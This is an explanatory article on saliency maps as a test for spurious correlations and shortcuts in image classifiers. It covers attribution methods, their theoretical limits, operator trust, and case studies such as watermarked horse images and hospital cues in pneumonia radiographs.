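# Saliency maps as a test for spurious correlations in image classifiers, and as a basis for operator trust

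## How saliency maps are made and what reviewers use them for

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each pixel or region of an image by its effect on an image classifier's output. Software usually shows the scores as a heatmap over the image. Reviewers, who judge a classifier before or during its use, use these maps to check whether the model recognises the object itself or something that tends to appear alongside it. A correlation between an image feature and a label is spurious if it holds in the training data but not in other settings where people may use the model. A shortcut is a spurious feature that the model has learned to use.

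The standard example of a spurious correlation involves photographs of cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that a commercial recognition service gave to three of them. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a third picture, also by the sea, the most specific correct label was "mammal".

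Accuracy on ordinary test images cannot reveal this problem. Developers normally set aside a random part of their collection for testing, so cows appear on grass about as often in the test images as in the training images. A model that responds to grass therefore gives nearly the same answers as one that responds to cows, and their scores are similar.

Three photographs are too few to show a general pattern, and Beery and colleagues went on to measure the gap with camera traps, fixed cameras that animals trigger by moving past them. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. It named the wrong animal in 19.06% of photographs taken by the same cameras on other days, and in 41.04% of photographs from nine new locations with a similar mix of species. Scenery probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since lighting and camera type also change with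 the location. When the researchers cropped each photograph to the animal, both error rates fell, but the rate at new locations (19.56%) was still more than double the rate at familiar ones (8.14%).

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2018. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report results on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. An ordinarily trained classifier got 93.6% of the test images right, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers trained without the 240 mismatched images, accuracy in the worst combination fell to 33.4%. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model prompted to ignore the background, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6%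 in its worst combination without training on Waterbirds.

A reviewer who has pictures of cows on beaches can run the model on them. Such pictures are correlation-breaking cases, meaning images in which the spurious feature and the label do not go together as they did in training. Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that these images are often unavailable. A saliency map then looks attractive because it needs only an ordinary image and the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made the case for this kind of check with a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Scores for individual words showed that it relied on "Posting", a word that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99%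 of them about atheism. Saliency maps are supposed to show in a similar way which parts of an image a classifier relies on.

### Six ways to score a pixel

An attribution method is a procedure that computes the scores. Given an image $x$, a classifier computes a number $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and the class with the highest number becomes the label.

Occlusion is the most literal method: cover part of the image and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to find out whether their network located the object or just used its surroundings. If $x_{-r}$ is the image with region $r$ covered, the score of that region is the drop

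$$O_c(r) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{-r}).$$

In one picture, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball", since the picture also contained a ball. The map is only as fine as the grid of squares, and each position requires another run of the model. A finer grid can also miss features the model relies on. For *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), an article from PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, Bertrand, Pearce and Thain trained a cat-and-dog classifier on pictures in which every cat carried a watermark. The map revealed the watermark when the squares were large but missed it when they were small, because the method covers only one square at a time.

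Input gradients replace the grey square with calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|.$$

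The index $k$ runs over the three colour channels, and the map $M$ keeps the largest value among them. One backward pass through the network scores every pixel, so the map has the full resolution of the image. The map measures only how much the class score would move if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. It does not measure the effect of a large change, such as removing all the grass.

Raw gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivative for one pixel while they added noise too faint for a person to see, and found that it swung sharply. Their remedy was to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

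$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on their photographs, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The resulting map still has one score per pixel, but each score is now an average sensitivity over images close to the original. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This standard is awkward for anyone looking for shortcuts, because it would penalize a method that correctly showed a model's use of grass in the background.

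A gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving the input from 0 to 2 is what raised the output to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, usually an all-black image, to the actual image:

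$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. In general, the scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness, so each pixel's score is its share of the difference between the output for this image and the output for a black one. Computing the gradient 20 to 300 times usually brings the sum within 5% of that difference. A black pixel scores zero because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same side effect for maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, which never highlight a black ball on a white background.

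Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which has high values where some pattern occurs in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid $A^k$, and use the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

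ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only where there is evidence for the class. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 × 14 cells. On an input 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, and the smooth blob a reviewer sees is an enlargement of this grid. The map can separate a cat from a dog next to it, but as Selvaraju and colleagues admit, it leaves unclear what about the cat made the network choose "tiger cat".

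LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the network's insides. It cuts the image into superpixels, patches of adjoining similar pixels, then greys out random selections of them and runs the classifier on each altered copy. Let $z'$ be the list of ones and zeros that marks which patches remain in a copy $z$, and let $f(z)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the class. LIME fits a linear model to these outputs, with the weights $w$ that minimise

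$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The factor $\pi_x$ makes copies that resemble the original count more, where $D$ is a distance between images. The user limits how many patches can have a non-zero weight. A patch's weight estimates how much its presence adds to the output as other patches are included or removed. In 2016, computing these weights took about ten minutes per image for a large network.

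LIME can't show detail finer than the patches it divides an image into, so the choice of patches affects the explanation. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of dividing images from biology and found that the regions marked as relevant varied strongly. Quick-Shift, the algorithm LIME relied on, agreed least with the areas a person had marked. No set of patches can explain behaviour that doesn't depend on a particular part of the image, such as that of a model, mentioned by Ribeiro and colleagues, that labels any sepia photograph "retro".

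The six methods compute six different quantities, so their maps need not agree. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) compares several methods for a different purpose, rating image generators. Grad-CAM and its relatives gave coarse maps that often centred on similar regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad gave finer and more varied ones. The same scores can also produce different maps depending on how they are displayed. Smilkov and colleagues had to decide whether to distinguish negative scores from positive ones or show only their size. They also capped the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

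### Two senses of "causal"

Calling a bright region the cause of a prediction can mean either that the region influenced the classifier's output or that it shows what makes the label correct. A shortcut is a cause only in the first sense.

In one sense, a feature is causal if altering it changes the model's output. If repainting the grass as sand flips the label from "cow" to "camel", the grass was a cause of the model's label "cow". Occlusion tests for this directly, though crudely, and the other methods approximate it in different ways.

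In the other sense, a feature is causal if its link to the label persists when the setting changes. That is a fact about the world, and it would be true or false if nobody had trained a model. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky and colleagues, calls a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the formal version. For the causally relevant features $X_S$, the distribution of the label $Y$ is the same in any two environments $e$ and $e'$:

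$$P^{e}(Y \mid X_S) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S).$$

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) gives an example in which grass is present in 80% of the cow pictures in one collection and 90% in another. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, and that camels stand on grass in 20% of their pictures in the first collection and 10% in the second. Then a grassy picture shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first collection and 0.9 in the second, so grass fails the condition, while the shape of the cow meets it. The paper adds that the second collection should not be necessary, because the cow is in 100% of the cow pictures and the grass is not. One collection is enough only if some of its cows are not on grass.

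The term "causal feature" is best kept for features whose link to the label persists across environments. Grass changes the output of a model that uses it, but it is not a causal feature. A cow's horns may be a causal feature even if a given model never uses them. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that even a predictor built on truly invariant features can have a different error rate in a new environment.

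Saliency methods compute a map from the model, the image and sometimes a baseline or noise, and use no information about other settings. If grass and horns affected a model's output in exactly the same way, they would get the same score, and no refinement of the method would change that. The reviewer has to supply the knowledge that cows can also appear outside pastures.

### From a bright region to a verdict

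A reviewer who sees brightness on the grass and turns the model down has taken five steps, usually without noticing most of them:

1. The map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible to a person.
2. The reviewer has correctly named what is in the bright region.
3. The feature in it is spurious.
4. The pattern holds beyond this one image.
5. The model therefore deserves rejection, or restriction to settings where the correlation holds.

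Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows independently what a trained network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished the model's errors from the attribution method's errors, so they turned to axioms. Formal results of that kind provide evidence about faithfulness, as do experiments with planted shortcuts, which are spurious features that experimenters add to the training images so that they know what the model has picked up. Comparing methods with each other is a weaker check. Over 2,510 images, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion. This was higher than for the other methods they compared, but low for two methods that are both supposed to show which regions matter.

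Naming the feature that a map highlights is often harder than it looks. Hinns and Martens observe that a map shows which pixels are influential but not what they represent. Google PAIR trained one model to tell the animals apart by colour. Its maps highlighted the face and body, which most people would take for sensible behaviour. The maps marked the right region, but the obvious name for the feature there was wrong because the model was using colour. Experiments in which people judge classifiers from maps test this naming step together with the verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one such experiment with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow.

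Reviewers commonly use location to decide that a feature is spurious. They compare the map's bright region with an object mask, a usually hand-drawn outline of the part of the image that ought to decide the label, and treat brightness outside the mask as a bad sign. But context can be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly for which the map also highlights the leaf, and they accept that surroundings may contribute to a prediction. Comparing maps with accuracy in new settings would show whether a map centred on the object goes with good performance there.

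Each saliency map covers only one image. In PASCAL VOC, a widely used benchmark, about 20% of the horse pictures in the training set carried a watermark that models learned to exploit, so a reviewer who opens a handful of horse maps could easily miss it. Hinns and Martens consider it infeasible to go through large numbers of maps by hand, so they use a segmentation model to outline named parts of each image. They then calculate each part's mean saliency, which is the sum of the map's scores inside the outline divided by the number of pixels there. Averages over many images show which parts the maps repeatedly highlight. The part names also help reviewers identify what is highlighted, but someone has to list the parts first. For one experiment, ChatGPT proposed twelve parts per class and the researchers edited the lists. The results leave out any shortcut that nobody thought to list.

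Case reports follow the steps through to a decision. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each. It did well on validation images from the same search engine, but its accuracy at test time was lower, at 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers suspected that the model was using gender. They counted the images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, a retrained model reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The location rule would have passed the first model, because the bright region was on the person, inside any outline that a reviewer would have drawn. The map prompted the suspicion, which the count and the retraining then confirmed. A success like this shows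 that the whole sequence can work, but not how often reviewers look at a map and wrongly conclude that the model has no problem.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed, from trusting a prediction enough to act on it. Reviewers need the first kind of trust, but operators work with a model's outputs case by case and must decide many times a day whether to trust a particular prediction.

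The usual vocabulary for operator trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since someone short of time may follow a system they distrust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

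On these definitions, a rise in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model less than was warranted. That does happen. Ribeiro and colleagues start from the worry that people will not use a model they don't trust, which is a real loss if the model is sound. But the Waterbirds classifier is right 93.6% of the time overall and wrong about one time in four on the worst combination of bird and background. An operator whose trust matches the overall accuracy will accept its outputs for every kind of picture, including these. That trust is correct on average but already too high for these pictures, and more trust would make things worse.

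A saliency map can look better while the model stays the same. SmoothGrad, for example, produces a smoother map than raw gradients do without changing any of the network's weights. Switching to SmoothGrad may lead operators to trust a classifier more, but its predictions are exactly as dependable as before. The extra trust might still be deserved if they had trusted the classifier too little, but nothing about the smoothing makes that likely.

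A study's findings about trust also depend on what it records. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw maps from three differently trained models and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." These ratings measure reported trust but not reliance, which is whether the students would have acted on the classification. To measure calibration, a study has to include wrong outputs and count how often people go along with them.

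## What a map can and cannot prove

Even if a reviewer knew that every score in a saliency map reflected what the classifier computes, a high score would not show that the feature has any statistical association with the label. A feature can score high without any such association even in a model that only subtracts one of its two inputs from the other.

### High scores for noise

Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $n$ be noise that has nothing to do with the label. One input contains both, and the other contains only the noise:

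$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y.$$

The model $f$ is always right. It needs $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$, but $x_2$ alone predicts the label no better than chance.

Take $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, so $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. The gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives scores of 4 and −3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores because the model is linear. A heatmap that shows only the size of the scores would colour both inputs brightly. If the noise is −3 instead, the scores become −2 and 3, and the noise looks like the only evidence for the label.

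An input like $x_2$ is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the label, but it improves predictions because it is related to the noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. The paper suggests that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) explains that a model might use part of the background to estimate how bright the scene is and correct the brightness of the object.

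A reviewer who saw a bright patch of background and rejected such a model for using a shortcut would be mistaken, because a suppressor, unlike a shortcut, doesn't correlate with the label in the training data. The model may still be fragile, since the subtraction works only if both inputs contain the same noise. If the noise in $x_2$ changes to $n'$ in a new setting, the output becomes $y + n - n'$. This weakness differs from relying on a spurious correlation, but the map can look the same in both cases.

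Haufe and others published the argument in 2014, using simple linear examples. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which scores popular methods give in a slightly more general case. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and the weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

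$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

If the noise in the two inputs has a correlation of 0.9, and the informative input has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large as the informative input's. Looking only at the highest scores therefore doesn't solve the problem. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME all gave the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise was correlated.

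Pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness, did too. It removes a feature and measures how much worse the model's predictions become, and removing $x_2$ does make them worse. A map that highlights the suppressor therefore passes this test, and in one sense this is correct, since the model does subtract $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues answer that people want more from a map than that. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that depends statistically on the label. Haufe and colleagues turn this definition into a requirement called the statistical association property, under which a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is associated with the label. Whether a method without this property is wrong depends on the question it is used to answer. The score of −3 correctly describes the role of $x_2$ in the formula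 for $f$, but a reviewer looking for spurious correlations also needs to know how $x_2$ is related to the label, which the score does not show.

Pattern, the remedy from 2014, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, if both labels are equally common, the score is $\mathrm{Cov}(y + n, y) = 1$ for $x_1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(n, y) = 0$ for $x_2$. Brain researchers use this correction to interpret models that relate connections between brain regions to behaviour, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

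Image classifiers need a more elaborate method, because the important features differ from image to image. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose one, PatternLocal, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one image, such as the one LIME fits, then uses similar images from the training data to measure how each part of the image varies with the approximation's output. In a test problem with three inputs, the first two jointly determined the label and the third contained only noise. Gradients and LIME gave the third input a substantial score, which PatternLocal reduced almost to zero. PatternLocal needs representative training data and image parts that correspond from one picture to the next. It also can't separate shortcuts from causal features, because grass varies with the output of a model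 that uses grass and so keeps its score.

Clark and colleagues tested whether suppressors make attribution maps for images worse. They made 40,000 small pictures per task, each with a T-shaped or L-shaped figure on a background, and trained networks to sort them. In one version, the background noise was independent from pixel to pixel. In another, they smoothed it, so that pixels next to the figure carried information about the noise on the figure and became suppressors. Across sixteen attribution methods, the maps mostly got worse with the smoothed noise. When the figures could move and rotate, a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, beat nearly every method. Clark and colleagues admit that the figures were unusually conspicuous in that task, which probably helped the edge detector. The comparison may understate how well attribution methods work on ordinary photographs, but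 it shows that a map can trace the object without containing any information about the model.

### Two correct methods, two verdicts

Redundancy creates the opposite problem: a feature that could decide the output alone may get a score of zero. Let a model respond to the object or the background, whichever gives the stronger signal:

$$f(o, b) = \max(o, b), \qquad o = b = 1.$$

For example, a classifier might output 1 for an image of a cow in a pasture. If a reviewer covers only the cow or only the grass, the one still visible keeps the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero.

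Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output among the features. They average each feature's contribution over every order in which one could add the features to an empty image. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the background gets

$$\tfrac12\big[v(\{b\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{o,b\}) - v(\{o\})\big] = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5,$$

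and the object gets 0.5 as well. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, approximates these values.

Both calculations are correct. Removing the background alone does not change the output, and 0.5 is a fair share of an output that either feature could produce. But a reviewer with the occlusion map would see no sign of the background and might approve the model, while a reviewer with the Shapley values would see equal weight on the grass and the cow and might reject it. The model would recognise a cow on a beach ($o = 1$, $b = 0$), but it would also report a cow in every empty pasture ($o = 0$, $b = 1$), as running it on those two pictures would show.

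Even methods that satisfy the same axioms can disagree. If the object's signal rises slightly, to 1.01, it is always larger than the background's along the straight path from a black image, so Integrated Gradients gives the object 1.01 and the background 0. The Shapley values are 0.51 for the object and 0.5 for the background. Both pairs of scores add up to the output, so the reviewer can't use completeness, the property that made Integrated Gradients attractive, to choose between them.

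Similar disagreements occur with trained models. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied input gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME to a model that looks for security flaws in program code. The three methods gave one word in the code a positive score, a negative score and a score near zero. Deleting the highest-scored words didn't settle which method was right. In one example, deleting the 20% of words scored highest by either gradient method lowered the model's confidence by about 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

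### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what anyone can infer from such scores in general. Its theorem, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output on the baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method must score each feature as if its own function were the whole model.

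The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its value in the image, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the reviewer is asking about. A black image normally does.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size, built from ReLU units, meet this condition.

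Now suppose a reviewer uses a feature's score to decide whether changing the feature within the neighbourhood affects the output. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a model that does react, and specificity is the probability of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Whatever rule the reviewer applies to the score,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

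Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

Four single-input models show how this can happen. The image is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0, so by completeness the score is $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Score | Slope at the image |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $f(x) = \min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $f(x) = \min(2x, 2 - 2x)$ | 0 | −2 |
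| $f(x) = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

A model can score either 0 or 1 whether or not it reacts to small changes in the image. This is possible because models' slopes can change at different points on the path from the baseline to the image, and the score combines behaviour along that path with behaviour near the image. The proof uses the same idea to construct a suitable model for any combination of score and local behaviour.

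The theorem concerns worst cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory doesn't rule out better results for ordinarily trained networks. They therefore trained networks on three standard image datasets and tested whether a pixel's score predicted how much the output changed when they altered that pixel by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, as were gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are local methods that the theorem doesn't cover. On tabular data with few features, the local methods sometimes did much better. The image experiment tested single pixels, but a reviewer usually wants to know about a region, such as a patch of grass or a watermark. Although the theorem extends to groups of features, the experiment doesn't show how well scores work for whole regions in trained networks.

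All these methods still recover the model's behaviour if it is linear, and a plain gradient still reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. Of the six methods described earlier, only Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, so the theorem does not apply to the other five, although they have other problems.

A reviewer can also skip the scores and run the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the reviewer wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ from changes of up to $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, specificity is perfect and

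$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries about one feature give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may matter jointly. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

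### Where, but not what

A saliency map can only give a score to each location in an image. The object and the background in these examples occupy separate locations, but many properties, such as blur, brightness, texture and the type of scanner used, affect many or all of the pixels.

Consider a classifier that uses nothing but the average brightness of an image with $N$ pixels:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i.$$

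A classifier that scores an image by the average brightness of its $N$ pixels would be using a shortcut if, for instance, one hospital's scanner produced brighter images and that hospital treated sicker patients. The gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is the same everywhere. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel the score $x_i/N$, so its map is a faint copy of the image. In a photograph of a white cow on dark grass, the map would highlight the cow, and a reviewer would probably conclude that the model had detected the cow.

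Something similar happens with blur. One simple measure of sharpness is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Its gradient is zero in flat areas and large where the brightness changes abruptly. A model that relied on this measure would therefore produce maps that trace edges, including the outline of the object. These maps wouldn't look unusual, because saliency maps often resemble the output of an edge detector, as Haufe and colleagues note. Researchers have measured such failures on classifiers trained with blurred backgrounds.

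A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself. The maps for Google PAIR's colour-based classifier and for the doctor-and-nurse classifier of Selvaraju and colleagues highlighted the animal or the person. A cow's shape and the colour of its hide occupy the same pixels, so a map that gives each pixel a single score can't show which one the model uses, however sharp it is. To find out, the reviewer would have to change one property and keep the other, for example by recolouring the cow.

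### Maps as hypotheses

A defender of saliency maps can accept all of this and still recommend them as a way to decide what to check, which is how a map helped with the doctor-and-nurse classifier. Maps used this way don't have to prove anything. They can be wrong quite often and still be useful, if checking takes little effort and their suggestions are better than random ones. The defender can add that suppressors are a problem only for people who read a map as a statement about the label, when the method was built to describe the model. The defender can also argue that the impossibility theorem is about the worst model in a very large class, whereas reviewers work with models trained on real images.

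Some evidence supports the use of saliency maps. He and colleagues gradually trained an image network to respond to a planted trigger, a pattern that makes it choose a particular label. At each stage, they recorded the network's confidence in that label and the share of the trigger that fell within the 10% of the image that the map scored highest. The correlation between the two was 0.979 for gradient maps and 0.607 for LIME. This suggests that some maps of trained networks can be much better than guesses when the shortcut is a compact mark. But it is one example, and the trigger had a definite location, so it is weak evidence about shortcuts such as brightness or blur.

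A pattern suggested by one map may not hold for the model as a whole. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a classifier of film reviews, in which the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48 in one sentence. Only 3.1% of words that are even more positive scored at least that high. To be right 90% of the time, a rule predicting the scores of those words had to allow anything from −0.01 to 1, which makes it nearly useless. The example involves text, but a reviewer who generalises from one picture with highlighted grass takes the same risk. Treating the map as a hypothesis means checking more pictures before deciding anything.

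The defender's other suggestion, to ask narrower questions, works when the reviewer's own question is narrow. Gradients are dependable for tiny changes, but replacing grass with sand is a large change. Repeated queries are better for testing large changes, because a reviewer can treat the whole background as one feature and swap it. Editing images is a common way to check a suspicion. Someone still has to decide what to vary, because a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and searching all their combinations is infeasible. A map can help by narrowing the search, although the evidence then comes from the queries.

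The defence that a saliency map is a hypothesis justifies following up a suspicious map, but it gives no reason to approve a model because its maps look right. A bright background gives the reviewer something to test, but a map centred on the object usually doesn't, so the reviewer is likely to stop there. Yet a model that uses the colour of the hide or the sharpness of the picture could produce exactly this map. Occlusion also gives no warning when a model that recognises the cow would label an empty pasture as a cow too.

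## Shortcuts found in trained classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups reported shortcuts in classifiers that had scored well on ordinary test images. Saliency maps provided the first clue in some cases and contributed little in others. In every case, the researchers also ran a check that didn't depend on a map.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC, the image collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small local patterns in each part of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network that had first been trained on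 ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their test scores for horses were almost the same, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures of the class above other pictures.

The maps differed far more. Lapuschkin and colleagues made them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of the layer below and repeats the division until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ receives

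$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

so the pixel scores add up to the output. For the deep network, the bright region covered the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it covered the lower left corner, where the tag was. Nobody had noticed these tags when the benchmark was set up, and people rarely look through all 9,963 pictures.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier called it a horse. The deep network served as a control, because general damage to the horse picture from the edit would probably have affected both models. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic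 but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The same classifier recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water is less clearly a spurious cue than the tag, because most boats are on water wherever people use the model. The cue will often work, but it fails for a boat in a dry dock.

### Hospital cues in radiographs

Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are, so a network that can identify where a radiograph was taken can use that as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above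 a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital therefore gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When the researchers tested the network on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

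To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. Since the training sets differed only in where the cases came from, this is strong evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

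The maps in this study come from a different network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. It identified 99.95% of the NIH images correctly. Its maps highlighted the corners of the images, especially a metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A reviewer who covered the token because the maps highlighted it would have left many other cues in place.

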